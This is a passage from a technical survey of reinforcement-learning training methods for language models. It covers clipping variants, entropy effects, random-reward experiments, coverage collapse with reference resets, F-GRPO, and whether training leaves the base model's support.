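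BandPO did better than Clip-Higher on all four, though by less than half a point on the two largest. Its advantage on pass@32 seems to come from its stricter limit on common tokens. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra room for rare tokens, but the relaxed version has that room too and scores about the same as Clip-Higher or worse. On the three-billion-parameter model, BandPO and Clip-Higher both kept entropy much higher than symmetric clipping did. Entropy at the end of training was about 0.2 with BandPO, compared with 0.02 with symmetric clipping.

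DPPO, from Qi and colleagues, also limits the change in the distribution. It removes a token's gradient only if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence between the old and new policies already exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to about 0.1 before DPPO removed the gradient raising it, while a token that started at 0.9 would lose the gradient lowering it at about 0.8.

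To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did so, while methods that didn't limit how far the policy moved eventually collapsed. A much weaker rule also prevented the collapse. It blocked an update only if the response had failed and the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which was true of at most 0.5% of updates. Rare tokens can't lose that much probability, so the danger in this test came from suppressing probable tokens too strongly.

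In larger runs, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached higher average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. These results are evidence that DPPO is a good training method, but average accuracy doesn't show how DPPO affects effective support.

### How the two bounds affect entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of the two bounds by starting with random rewards. Advantages are then independent of the response, so updates that raise a response's probability and updates that lower it cancel on average unless clipping removes some of them.

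In a language model, the updates that clipping removes are mostly to rare tokens, because one token usually has most of the probability. On school arithmetic problems, Park and colleagues found that the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. At such positions, the upper bound lowers entropy relative to unclipped training by stopping the probabilities of rare tokens from rising further, while the lower bound raises entropy by stopping them from falling further. When training started from random weights, which make the policy close to uniform, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

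With the bounds set at 0.8 and 1.2, the upper bound had the stronger effect and entropy fell, perhaps partly because the bounds aren't symmetric in logarithms. A token's log-probability has to rise by 0.18 to reach the upper bound but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one.

The theory assumes a separate logit for every token, so Park and colleagues also tested a real model with correct rewards. After one update, they copied the full training state and made the next update with neither bound, one bound or both. The upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006. These changes come from a single update and can accumulate over a training run.

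They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each bound removed in turn. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

| Bounds | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, at 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No lower bound | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| No upper bound | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper bound raised pass@32 by five points and left accuracy almost unchanged. This is fairly direct evidence that upper clipping reduces the number of problems a trained model can solve in a few dozen attempts. The comparison is only between training runs, so it doesn't show whether any of the trained models solves more problems than the base model.

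Clipping is only one cause of falling entropy. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping bound, entropy rose with random rewards but still fell with correct ones. Learning to avoid wrong answers also narrows the distribution, as expected from the squeezing effect.

### Keeping the gradient or clipping whole responses

CISPO limits the weight of a token's gradient without ever setting it to zero. For each sampled token, the update is proportional to

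min(w, cap) · A · ∇ log π

and the optimizer treats the capped ratio as a constant. If a rare token in a successful response has a ratio of 3 and the cap is 2, the token still gets an upward push with a weight of 2, whereas PPO would give it none. According to Qi and colleagues, the motivation was that tokens important for reasoning often start out improbable and lose their gradient under ordinary clipping.

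The drawback of CISPO is that it keeps updating the policy, however far it has already moved. In the stability test, CISPO collapsed earlier than the same method without a cap. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap is harmful because it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens. A large model trained with CISPO also collapsed in one of their main comparisons.

Dwyer and colleagues replace clipping with a smoothed ratio, (1 − α)w + α, which pulls the ratio towards 1 and leaves a gradient everywhere. They report better accuracy than with clipping when training a model specialized in mathematics. The gradient of this objective is exactly the unclipped gradient multiplied by 1 − α. They argue that the method does more than reduce the learning rate, but for a given batch this constant factor is the only difference from the unclipped policy update, and optimizers such as Adam largely cancel it.

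GSPO clips one ratio per response. It takes the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/|y|)

where π_old is the policy that generated the rollouts and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. A rare token can then change a lot without losing its own gradient, provided that the rest of the response changes little. If one token has a ratio of 3 and all the others have a ratio of 1, s is about 1.0011 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 1.0001 for one of 10,000. The band for s must therefore be much narrower than the usual band for single tokens. When s leaves the band in the direction that the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient, including any rare token that made the response succeed.

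CISPO and GSPO change only how the optimizer uses tokens already in a rollout, so neither affects how long it takes to sample a first success.

### Random rewards

If clipping favours common tokens, it might change a model's behaviour even when the rewards carry no information. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random, and Qwen's mathematics models still improved substantially on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues attributed the improvement to clipping's upper bound. Random increases in the probability of rare tokens soon reach this bound, while those for common tokens don't, so training would gradually reinforce what the model already tends to do.

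Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, so the gains don't require clipping. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, in line with Park and colleagues' results. The gains therefore don't require a fall in entropy either.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs. This argument is weaker than the experiment because, with random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction and tends to average out, while the small bias from clipping can accumulate.

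They argue that clipping mainly keeps training stable. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the gains from random rewards to the model's initial accuracy, because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong responses when most responses are already correct.

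In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show that initial accuracy isn't the whole explanation either. They compared two checkpoints of the same seven-billion-parameter model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. They trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points.

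The results also depended on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Results varied widely between runs and checkpoints, and random rewards sometimes made a model much worse.

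These experiments varied the model and the prompt but not the clipping bounds, so they don't measure the effect of clipping. They show that large gains in accuracy can come from abilities the model already has, since random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. A rise in pass@1 after training with real rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a new way to solve problems.

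### Clipping as a limit on noise

Huang and colleagues instead treat clipping as a way to limit noise in the gradient estimate. When training reuses old rollouts, the ratio acts as an importance weight, and large weights make the estimate noisy. If a token's probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, it appears on average in one of every 10,000 old samples, with a weight of 100. The estimate can then depend mostly on whether a batch happens to contain that token.

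With clipping, the number of samples needed for a good policy provably depends on the chosen bounds, not on how large the ratios become. This result also requires a KL penalty measured from the policy that generated the batch. In this analysis, the penalty keeps the optimization manageable, while clipping only limits the noise. Clipping adds nothing when the penalty alone keeps the ratios small, as in the simpler linear model.

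Their choice of bounds also shows when clipping interferes with learning. They use the narrowest band that is sure to contain the best policy under the penalty:

exp(−2R/β) ≤ w ≤ exp(2R/β)

where R is the largest possible size of the reward and w is the ratio for a whole response. With β = R, the band runs from about 0.14 to 7.4. An upper bound of 1.2 would satisfy the same condition only if β were about 11 times R. The usual bounds apply to single tokens, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a narrow band can cut off improvements that the penalty would allow.

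For rare tokens, controlling noise conflicts with learning. A rare token that has just become much more likely may be a discovery, but it is also the largest source of noise in the next update from the same batch. Sampling a new batch removes this conflict because the probability ratio returns to 1 and the token, now more probable, appears more often. This requires more computation for rollouts.

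## How training loses correct responses, and resetting the reference policy

Training can also lose a good response that the base model produces often. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that this can happen even with exact gradients, no clipping and a separate logit for every response, so it doesn't require sampling noise or interference between prompts.

### Response coverage

Their proof uses a measure called response coverage. For a policy π it is

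C(π) = E[ 1 / π(best responses to x | x) ]

where the average runs over prompts x and the best responses are those with the highest reward. It is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so a lower value is better. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct response is a best response, and the base model's coverage on a single prompt is 1/c, or 10,000 in the running example.

Hard prompts dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on each of 99 prompts and once in a million attempts on the hundredth, its coverage is about 10,000. A single training prompt that the model almost never solves can therefore make any guarantee based on this measure useless.

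The probability that best-of-N sampling fails to return a best response is at most C/N, where C is the base model's coverage. Huang and colleagues ask which training algorithms have a similar guarantee, meaning that the number of samples and gradient steps they need grows at most polynomially with C.

### Losing the best response while reward rises

The paper's appendix gives a construction in which ordinary policy gradient has no such guarantee. For example, suppose a prompt asks for a program and the reward is the share of tests it passes. The better program passes every test and has a base probability of 1/6. The good program passes 97% and has a base probability of 1/3. A hundred bad programs pass none and split the remaining probability of 1/2 equally. Coverage is only 6, and 16 samples from the base model include the better program 95% of the time.

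The table shows results for the exact softmax gradient without a KL penalty. One unit of time is again one step at a learning rate of 1.

| Time | Good | Better | Bad, total | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 67% | 12% | 21% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.969 |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 0.010% | 0.011% | 0.970 |

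The better program falls behind because the good one starts out more likely and earns almost the same reward, as in the three-action example from Mei and colleagues. Once the good program dominates, the better program's advantage is only about 0.03, so its logit almost stops rising.

The good program's logit keeps rising as long as any bad programs remain. Each bad program is so improbable that its own logit hardly falls. The good program therefore takes probability from the better program and the bad ones at nearly the same rate, and the better program's probability falls to near zero along with theirs. The better program starts to recover only after about 10¹⁴ units of time.

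The number of bad responses matters a great deal. If a single bad program had the whole 50%, its logit would fall quickly, and the better program would never drop below about 16%, close to where it started. Language models can usually be wrong in very many ways, so the case with many bad responses is more realistic.

The theorem covers a family of such problems, in which the two best rewards differ by 3ε. For any learning rate α up to 0.2 and any KL coefficient, a policy that ends up within ε of the best possible reward, and stays there, needs at least

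exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

steps. On the way, its coverage value climbs above exp(1/(4√ε))/7, and average reward rises throughout this decline. The constants are loose. For the example above, where ε is 0.01, the formula guarantees only about one step. At ε = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.2, it guarantees 57 billion.

The construction requires graded rewards, such as partial credit for passing some tests. A choice between two opening tokens also meets this condition if the tokens lead to correct answers at different rates. If a verifier returns only 0 or 1, the expected reward on a prompt equals the total probability of correct responses, so training that raises this reward can't lower that total.

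### Why a penalty towards the base model acts too late

A KL penalty towards the base model discourages large changes, but it has to be weak for the policy to become good enough, which limits the protection it can offer. To get within 0.01 of the best reward, the policy must produce the better program at least twice as often as the good one. The base model produces it half as often as the good one, so the odds must rise by a factor of at least 4. In the closed-form optimum they rise by a factor of exp(0.03/β), so β can be at most 0.03/ln 4, or about 0.022. With β = 1, the best penalized policy has an average reward of only 0.71.

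At β = 0.022, the penalty does little while the better program is disappearing. It acts like a bonus equal to β times the logarithm of how many times rarer a response has become. When the better program has fallen from 17% to 1%, the bonus is about 0.06, and the gradient multiplies that by the program's probability, 0.01. As the program becomes rarer, the bonus grows only logarithmically, while the probability that multiplies it falls proportionally.

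The penalty eventually stops the decline, which would last longer without it. As ε shrinks, the proven minimum number of steps grows as exp(1/(16ε)) without the penalty, much faster than the exp(1/(4√ε)) with it.

Huang and colleagues also ran a variant with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, in which the best response starts with a probability of 1/16. They set the fixed penalty β to about 0.042, the strongest that still allowed an average reward slightly above 0.99. Training first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps.

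### Moving the reference

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but keep moving the reference. The procedure, which they call approximate policy mirror descent, repeats two steps:

1. Make the latest policy π_t the new reference.
2. Train until the policy is close to the best one under a strong penalty towards π_t.

If every round reaches its optimum exactly, it multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. After t rounds from the base model q, the policy is

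π_t(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(t r(y)/β)

In the example with β = 1, the better program's probability rises from 17% to 25% after 1 round, 40% after 10, 69% after 50 and 91% after 100. In general, exact rounds never lower the probability of the best responses. After t exact rounds, the average reward is within β ln C / t of the maximum.

The same formula describes a single run with the fixed base model as reference and a coefficient of β/t. Resets therefore change the intermediate policies but not the target policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, one exact round can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of e. The best responses stay common enough to produce a useful gradient.

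*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence and tests it with a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. Resets and a lower β produced similar reward-model scores, as the formula predicts, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward. The ideal optimum can't explain that difference, so the paper attributes it to the path training takes.

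In the variant with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, Huang and colleagues set β to about 1.28. Training reached an average reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and in 520 steps with a reset every ten, the fastest interval they tried. If they reset after every step, the penalty would have no effect, because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals the reference.

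### What the guarantee covers

Real training never reaches the optimum of a round exactly, and the errors add up. The main theorem says how accurate each round must be. If T rounds all end within

1 / (64 C T² ln(eT))

nats of their targets, the final reward is within β ln(2C)/T of the maximum. In addition, on most prompts every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half of their probability under the base model. With 100 rounds, "most" means at least 79% of prompts. For the example with C = 6, each round would have to end within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats of its target, which is extremely accurate.

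To show that a manageable number of gradient steps can reach this accuracy, Huang and colleagues assume a softmax linear policy, where a fixed set of numerical features describes every prompt and response, and training adjusts only one weight per feature. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The number of gradient steps needed by a simplified PPO with resets then grows roughly as C/ε³, where ε is again the permitted shortfall in reward. The guarantee doesn't extend directly to language models, because training adjusts all their layers. The analysis also treats a whole response as one choice.

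Some methods move the reference without an explicit penalty. To train the Kimi language models, developers fit the log ratio between the new policy and the current one to the rewards, by minimizing

E[ ( β log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − r(y) + r̄ )² ], with y sampled from π_t

where r̄ is the average reward. The current policy serves as the reference in each round. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for this method, although subtracting the average reward holds the policy closer to π_t than the ideal target and so requires more rounds. Online versions of DPO also sample from the current policy, but they keep the base model in the log ratio. They therefore share the optimum of a fixed penalty and are prone to the same collapse.

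The guarantee covers the total probability of the best responses to a prompt, so a rare correct solution can still vanish if a common one gains the probability it loses. It also covers only the preservation of what the base model can already do. Huang and colleagues leave open when training can go beyond preserving those abilities.

### Resets in ProRL

Developers reset the reference policy before this theory existed. The best-known case is NVIDIA's ProRL, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes its recipe. NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The programming and puzzle rewards were graded, so part of the training met the condition for coverage collapse.

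NVIDIA trained with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt, a sampling temperature of 1.2, clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.4, and a KL coefficient of 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, NVIDIA replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the current policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages. *Scaling Up RL* explains that without these resets, the KL term comes to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this typically stalls training after a few hundred steps.

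A KL coefficient β of 0.0001 seems too small for the original reference to have constrained the policy much, because in the closed-form optimum this β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(10,000). However, GRPO's estimate of the penalty gives a very large weight to tokens that have become much less likely than they were under the reference, so a few such tokens can matter even at this β.

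NVIDIA's training consisted of eight consecutive runs. The clearest evidence for resets comes from the start of the second run. The first had become unstable and its validation scores were falling, but they improved after a reset with otherwise unchanged settings. NVIDIA didn't continue the first run without a reset for comparison, and the reset also cleared the optimizer, which may have helped by itself. Several later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of rollouts or the length limit.

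ProRL doesn't test the theory of Huang and colleagues, because they recommend a penalty roughly the size of the reward and ProRL's was about 10,000 times weaker. ProRL moved the reference policy because the penalty was holding training back, whereas Huang and colleagues move it so that the penalty can be much stronger.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison for a related method, which adds samples from an earlier policy, the anchor, to on-policy training. Replacing the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak score than never replacing it. An anchor taken at the point of best performance led to a much higher final score than one taken after performance had dropped. Resets in general carry a similar risk, because a new reference lacks whatever the policy has already lost.

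### Forgetting rare solutions through sampling

Training can still lose individual solutions when rewards are only 0 and 1. Plyusov and colleagues attribute part of this loss to finite groups. By their formula in an earlier section, most groups that produce an update may contain no example of a rare correct method.

A case with three responses shows what such an update does. Suppose a group of G rollouts contains m copies of a common correct response a and G − m copies of a wrong response w, but no copy of a rare correct response b. If each response has its own logit, a small GRPO step with learning rate η changes the log-probability of b by

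η · (√(m(G − m)) / G) · (π(w) − π(a))

The rare solution gains probability as long as the wrong response is more likely than the common solution, and loses probability once the common solution is more likely. Plyusov and colleagues prove a more general result for a closely related update, that the total probability of correct responses can rise while the probability of correct responses outside the group falls.

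Intermediate group sizes are the most likely to lose rare correct responses. Very small groups seldom contain both successes and failures, so they rarely change the policy. Very large groups include the rare solutions, while intermediate groups produce many updates that miss them. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, intermediate groups concentrated the correct probability on the fewest responses. Only groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all of it.

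The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − m/G)^γ

where m is the number of successes. With γ = 0.5 and 16 rollouts, a group with one success keeps 97% of its weight and a group with 15 keeps 25%. This reduces the updates most likely to hurt a rare solution.

Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. They also collected 1,263 correct responses that were unusually improbable under the base model and measured how much their average log-probability per token fell.

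| Training | Rollouts per prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 | Fall in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO | 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

The dip at eight rollouts fits the explanation. F-GRPO removes the dip and matches the pass@256 that GRPO reaches with four times as many rollouts, but this only restores pass@256 to the base model's level. On three benchmarks from other areas, pass@256 was 70.7% for the base model, 55.9% after GRPO with eight rollouts and 63.3% after F-GRPO, so half of the loss remained.

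Simpler changes to GRPO also raised pass@256 on mathematics. Lowering the learning rate to match the average reduction in F-GRPO's updates raised it from 64.1% to 69.2%, which was most of F-GRPO's gain. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 raised it to 72.0%, more than F-GRPO did, although F-GRPO had the better pass@1. A penalty can therefore help preserve solutions in practice, despite the theorem about graded rewards. Weighting groups as F-GRPO does still raised pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms, by 3.9 points on average.

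A test on mazes suggests that missed alternatives explain only part of why training loses correct responses. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model to solve mazes and accepted only one path for each. With ordinary GRPO, pass@k at large k often dropped early in training and later recovered. F-GRPO reduced the drop, and with 128 rollouts it raised the final pass@256 from 76.9% to 96.5%. A maze with a single accepted path has no rarer solution to lose, so during the early drop the model must have been losing the path through some mazes while learning others, probably because all the mazes share the same weights.

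## Support of single tokens and support of whole responses

A model can give every token of a correct response a high probability and still almost never produce the whole response. Whether training has taken a model outside the base model's support therefore depends on whether support is defined over single tokens or whole responses.

In the token formulation, a correct response y is in the support if every token has a probability above a cutoff δ, given the tokens before it:

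q(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) > δ for every position i

In the response formulation, a prompt is in the support if its correct mass c is above a cutoff ε.

If both cutoffs are zero, the two formulations are equivalent, because a product is zero exactly when one of its factors is zero. If the cutoffs are positive, neither condition implies the other. Suppose a prompt asks for a sentence about any person, and the model begins with one of 10,000 equally likely names. Every response is correct, so c = 1, but each contains a token with probability 0.0001.

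Conversely, a long response can be very improbable even if none of its tokens is rare. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004. A response with 20 choices between two equally likely tokens has a probability of about one in a million, even if all its other tokens are certain. Training would probably never sample either response.

These figures equal the correct mass only if every departure from the response leads to a wrong answer. In real problems, the model can usually recover from some departures. If it can recover from half of them in the 1,000-token example, the chance of avoiding an unrecoverable departure is 99.5% at each token. The correct mass is then about 0.7%, roughly 150 times the earlier figure.

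Small improvements multiply in the same way. If training raises the probability of the right option at each of the 20 choices from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting them all right rises from about one in a million to 12%. Each token's probability less than doubles, but the response becomes about 127,000 times as likely. A model can therefore learn a response that it practically never produced before, using only tokens that were already likely.

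### Familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations

Training on the 20-choice prompt alone would take about a million samples to reach a first success. On a shorter prompt with five even choices, one response in 32 is correct, and a group of 16 rollouts contains a success 40% of the time. If training on short prompts raises the probability of each right choice to 0.9, and this carries over to the long prompt, the model will solve the long prompt 12% of the time without having trained on it.

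Experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily models learn to combine steps they know. Qu describes a study by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld the composition f(g(x)). The models then learned to compose the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill transferred to new settings.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result on problems that chain several calculations, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved the model substantially if it had first been trained on supervised examples with two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do each calculation separately.

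How often the models sampled complete solutions could explain the disagreement. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that when the reward depended only on the final answer, models that reliably carried out every step could still fail to improve if training never sampled a complete solution. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps made complete solutions appear, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

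### Rewards for final answers and for correct prefixes

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost of training depends on each kind of support. They describe the support of whole responses with the likelihood quantile. If y\*(x) is the correct response to prompt x, the likelihood quantile for a share λ of prompts is

Q(λ) = sup { α : P( q(y\*(x) | x) ≤ α ) ≤ λ }

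where P is the probability over prompts. In words, at most a share λ of prompts have a correct response whose probability is below Q(λ).

For example, suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.1 on 95% of prompts and 10⁻⁹ on the other 5%. Then Q(0.1) is 0.1, but Q(0.01) is 10⁻⁹. A developer who accepts an error rate of 10% can ignore the hard prompts, while one who wants 1% has to solve most of them.

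The token-level likelihood quantile, Q_tok(λ), is defined like the likelihood quantile, but it uses the probability of the least likely token in the correct response instead of the probability of the whole response. If a model guesses uniformly among k tokens at each of N positions, its likelihood quantile is 1/kᴺ and its token-level quantile is 1/k.

The proofs assume a softmax linear policy, like those of Huang and colleagues, and exactly one correct response per prompt. They also require features for which some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token at least γ above all alternatives, given a correct prefix.

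The training algorithm first tries the current policy. If that fails, it draws more responses from an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing. It updates only on correct responses, so the main cost is finding one. With a reward only for the final answer, the number of reward queries needed to reach an expected error of λ is at most about

( min( 1/Q(λ), kᴺ ) + 1/λ ) / γ²

leaving out logarithmic factors. If a verifier also checks every prefix, the number is at most about

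( N · min( 1/Q_tok(λ), k ) + 1/λ ) / γ²

When a response consists of 20 choices, each between two equally likely options, 1/Q is about a million, while N/Q_tok is 40. If only the final answer is rewarded, the search has to get all 20 choices right in the same attempt. Rewarding each correct prefix lets it find the right choices one at a time, in two attempts each on average.

In the worst case, no method that uses the base model and final-answer rewards can do much better. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct problems on which every such method needs about 1/(γ²Q(λ)) queries. They also prove that better pretraining can't always avoid the problem. If there are too few supervised examples to reduce the error to λ, then in the worst case the likelihood quantile at λ is no better than under uniform guessing, and reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards would need exponentially many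 queries to reach that error.

Language models may behave very differently from this worst case, since real prompts usually have many correct responses. The lower bound also shows only that some problems are this hard, and transfer from easier prompts may help on others.

The result for prefix rewards relies on an unusually informative verifier, which accepts a prefix only if it matches the one correct response so far. Someone with such a verifier could recover the whole response in at most N · k queries, without a model, by trying each token at each position. Real process reward models give imperfect estimates of whether a step is good. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently.

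They illustrate the theory with a simulated linear model that writes responses of N = 128 tokens from a vocabulary of k = 32, so kᴺ is about 10¹⁹² while N · k is only 4,096. The prompts fell into 32 clusters, and at the centres of four of them the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 training steps with final-answer rewards, all four probabilities were still near zero, whereas prefix rewards raised their average. The test error levelled off with final-answer rewards but continued to fall with prefix rewards.

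The failure with final-answer rewards is unsurprising because each cluster came up only about 128,000 times in training, far too few to expect a success at a probability of 10⁻¹². Training on other clusters was also unlikely to help, because the features that described prompts in different clusters hardly overlapped. The clusters shared only the weights that determine which token tends to follow which. Language models share much more between prompts, so the simulation is weak evidence of how much training on some prompts could help them with others.

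Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B-Base with its post-trained version, Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500, using 64 responses per problem. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile for large shares of problems, but for small enough shares both quantiles were zero. They interpret this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. The evidence is weak, because 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6%. The quantiles also don't show whether the two models failed on the same problems.

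### How the trained model's tokens rank in the base model

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measures how far training moves the probabilities of single tokens. The team took two models' responses to AIME 2024 problems. Both models were trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with DAPO and the other, called SimpleRL, with a more constrained form of GRPO. At every position in a response, the team gave the base model the same preceding text and compared its next-token probabilities with the trained model's. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from zero for identical distributions to about 0.69.

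| | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | More than 83% | More than 98% |
| Trained model's top token was in the base model's top three | More than 80% | More than 90% |
| Trained model's top token had a base probability below 0.01 | About 5% | Almost none |

The figures for top tokens cover only positions with a divergence above 0.1. Even at those positions, the two models had the same top token about 30% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses changed many more positions and more often promoted tokens with low probability under the base model.

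These few changes account for most of the gain in accuracy. The team let the base model write responses but had the trained model choose the token wherever the two models differed by more than a threshold. With SimpleRL, changing an average of 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to more than 25%, about the same as SimpleRL's own accuracy. With DAPO, changing 280 tokens, or 7.8%, raised accuracy to more than 44%.

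The reverse experiment gave a matching result. When SimpleRL wrote the responses, replacing 29 tokens with the base model's was enough to lower accuracy to the base model's level; for DAPO, it took 173. In both directions, accuracy changed gradually with the number of replaced tokens, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token.

The clipping bound affects which tokens training promotes. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an upper bound of 1.28 instead of 1.2 spread changes over more positions and made the largest changes smaller. It also promoted tokens with a low base probability more often, though still rarely.

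The claim that reinforcement learning cannot leave the base model's support describes these models' token choices fairly well, with some exceptions, but it restricts whole responses only weakly. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 1,000 positions, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible responses, and a model could learn to produce any of them without choosing an unlikely token.

The probabilities of individually plausible choices also multiply. If the base model gave each of 38 changed tokens a probability of 0.3, it would make all 38 choices with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. It could still solve the problem more often than that, because other choices can also lead to the right answer. Evidence about single tokens therefore can't establish how often the base model would succeed.

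The exceptions may matter more than one would expect from their small number. If a DAPO response has 100 positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top token has a base probability below 0.01 at about five of them. The probability that the base model would choose all five of these tokens is below one in ten billion. The Qwen team also notes that promoting these unlikely tokens may be important for the improvement in reasoning.

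All these ranks depend on the text before the token, which here was written by the trained model. Once a response has started with the right idea, the base model may assign high probability to every later step, even if it would hardly ever have started that way. For example, if the first token of a 1,000-token solution has a base probability of 0.0001 and all the others are nearly certain, the base model ranks 99.9% of the tokens first but would produce the solution only about once in 10,000 samples. This possibility is realistic because training changes the openings of responses more than their middles.

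### Sampling from a sharpened base model

A common version of the claim about whole responses is that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making its likely responses more likely still. If so, it should be possible to get similar results by sharpening the base model without any rewards. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by aiming to sample from the power distribution

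p_α(y) = q(y)^α / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They used α = 4. A response that is twice as likely as another under the base model is then 16 times as likely.

Sampling at a low temperature also sharpens the model, but one token at a time. Suppose token A has one continuation, which gives a response with a probability of 0.44, and token B has two, which give responses with a probability of 0.28 each. The base model therefore starts with B 56% of the time. With α = 2, the power distribution starts with A 55% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely response. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.5 starts with A only 38% of the time, less than the base model's 44%.

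Nobody can compute Z for realistic responses, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution. Their sampler writes a response in blocks. After each block, it repeatedly picks a random earlier position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version based mainly on the base model's probabilities. The method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling but needs no training or verifier.

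They compared the sampler with models trained by GRPO on MATH problems. The table shows accuracy with one final response per question on MATH-500, the programming benchmark HumanEval, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
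| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

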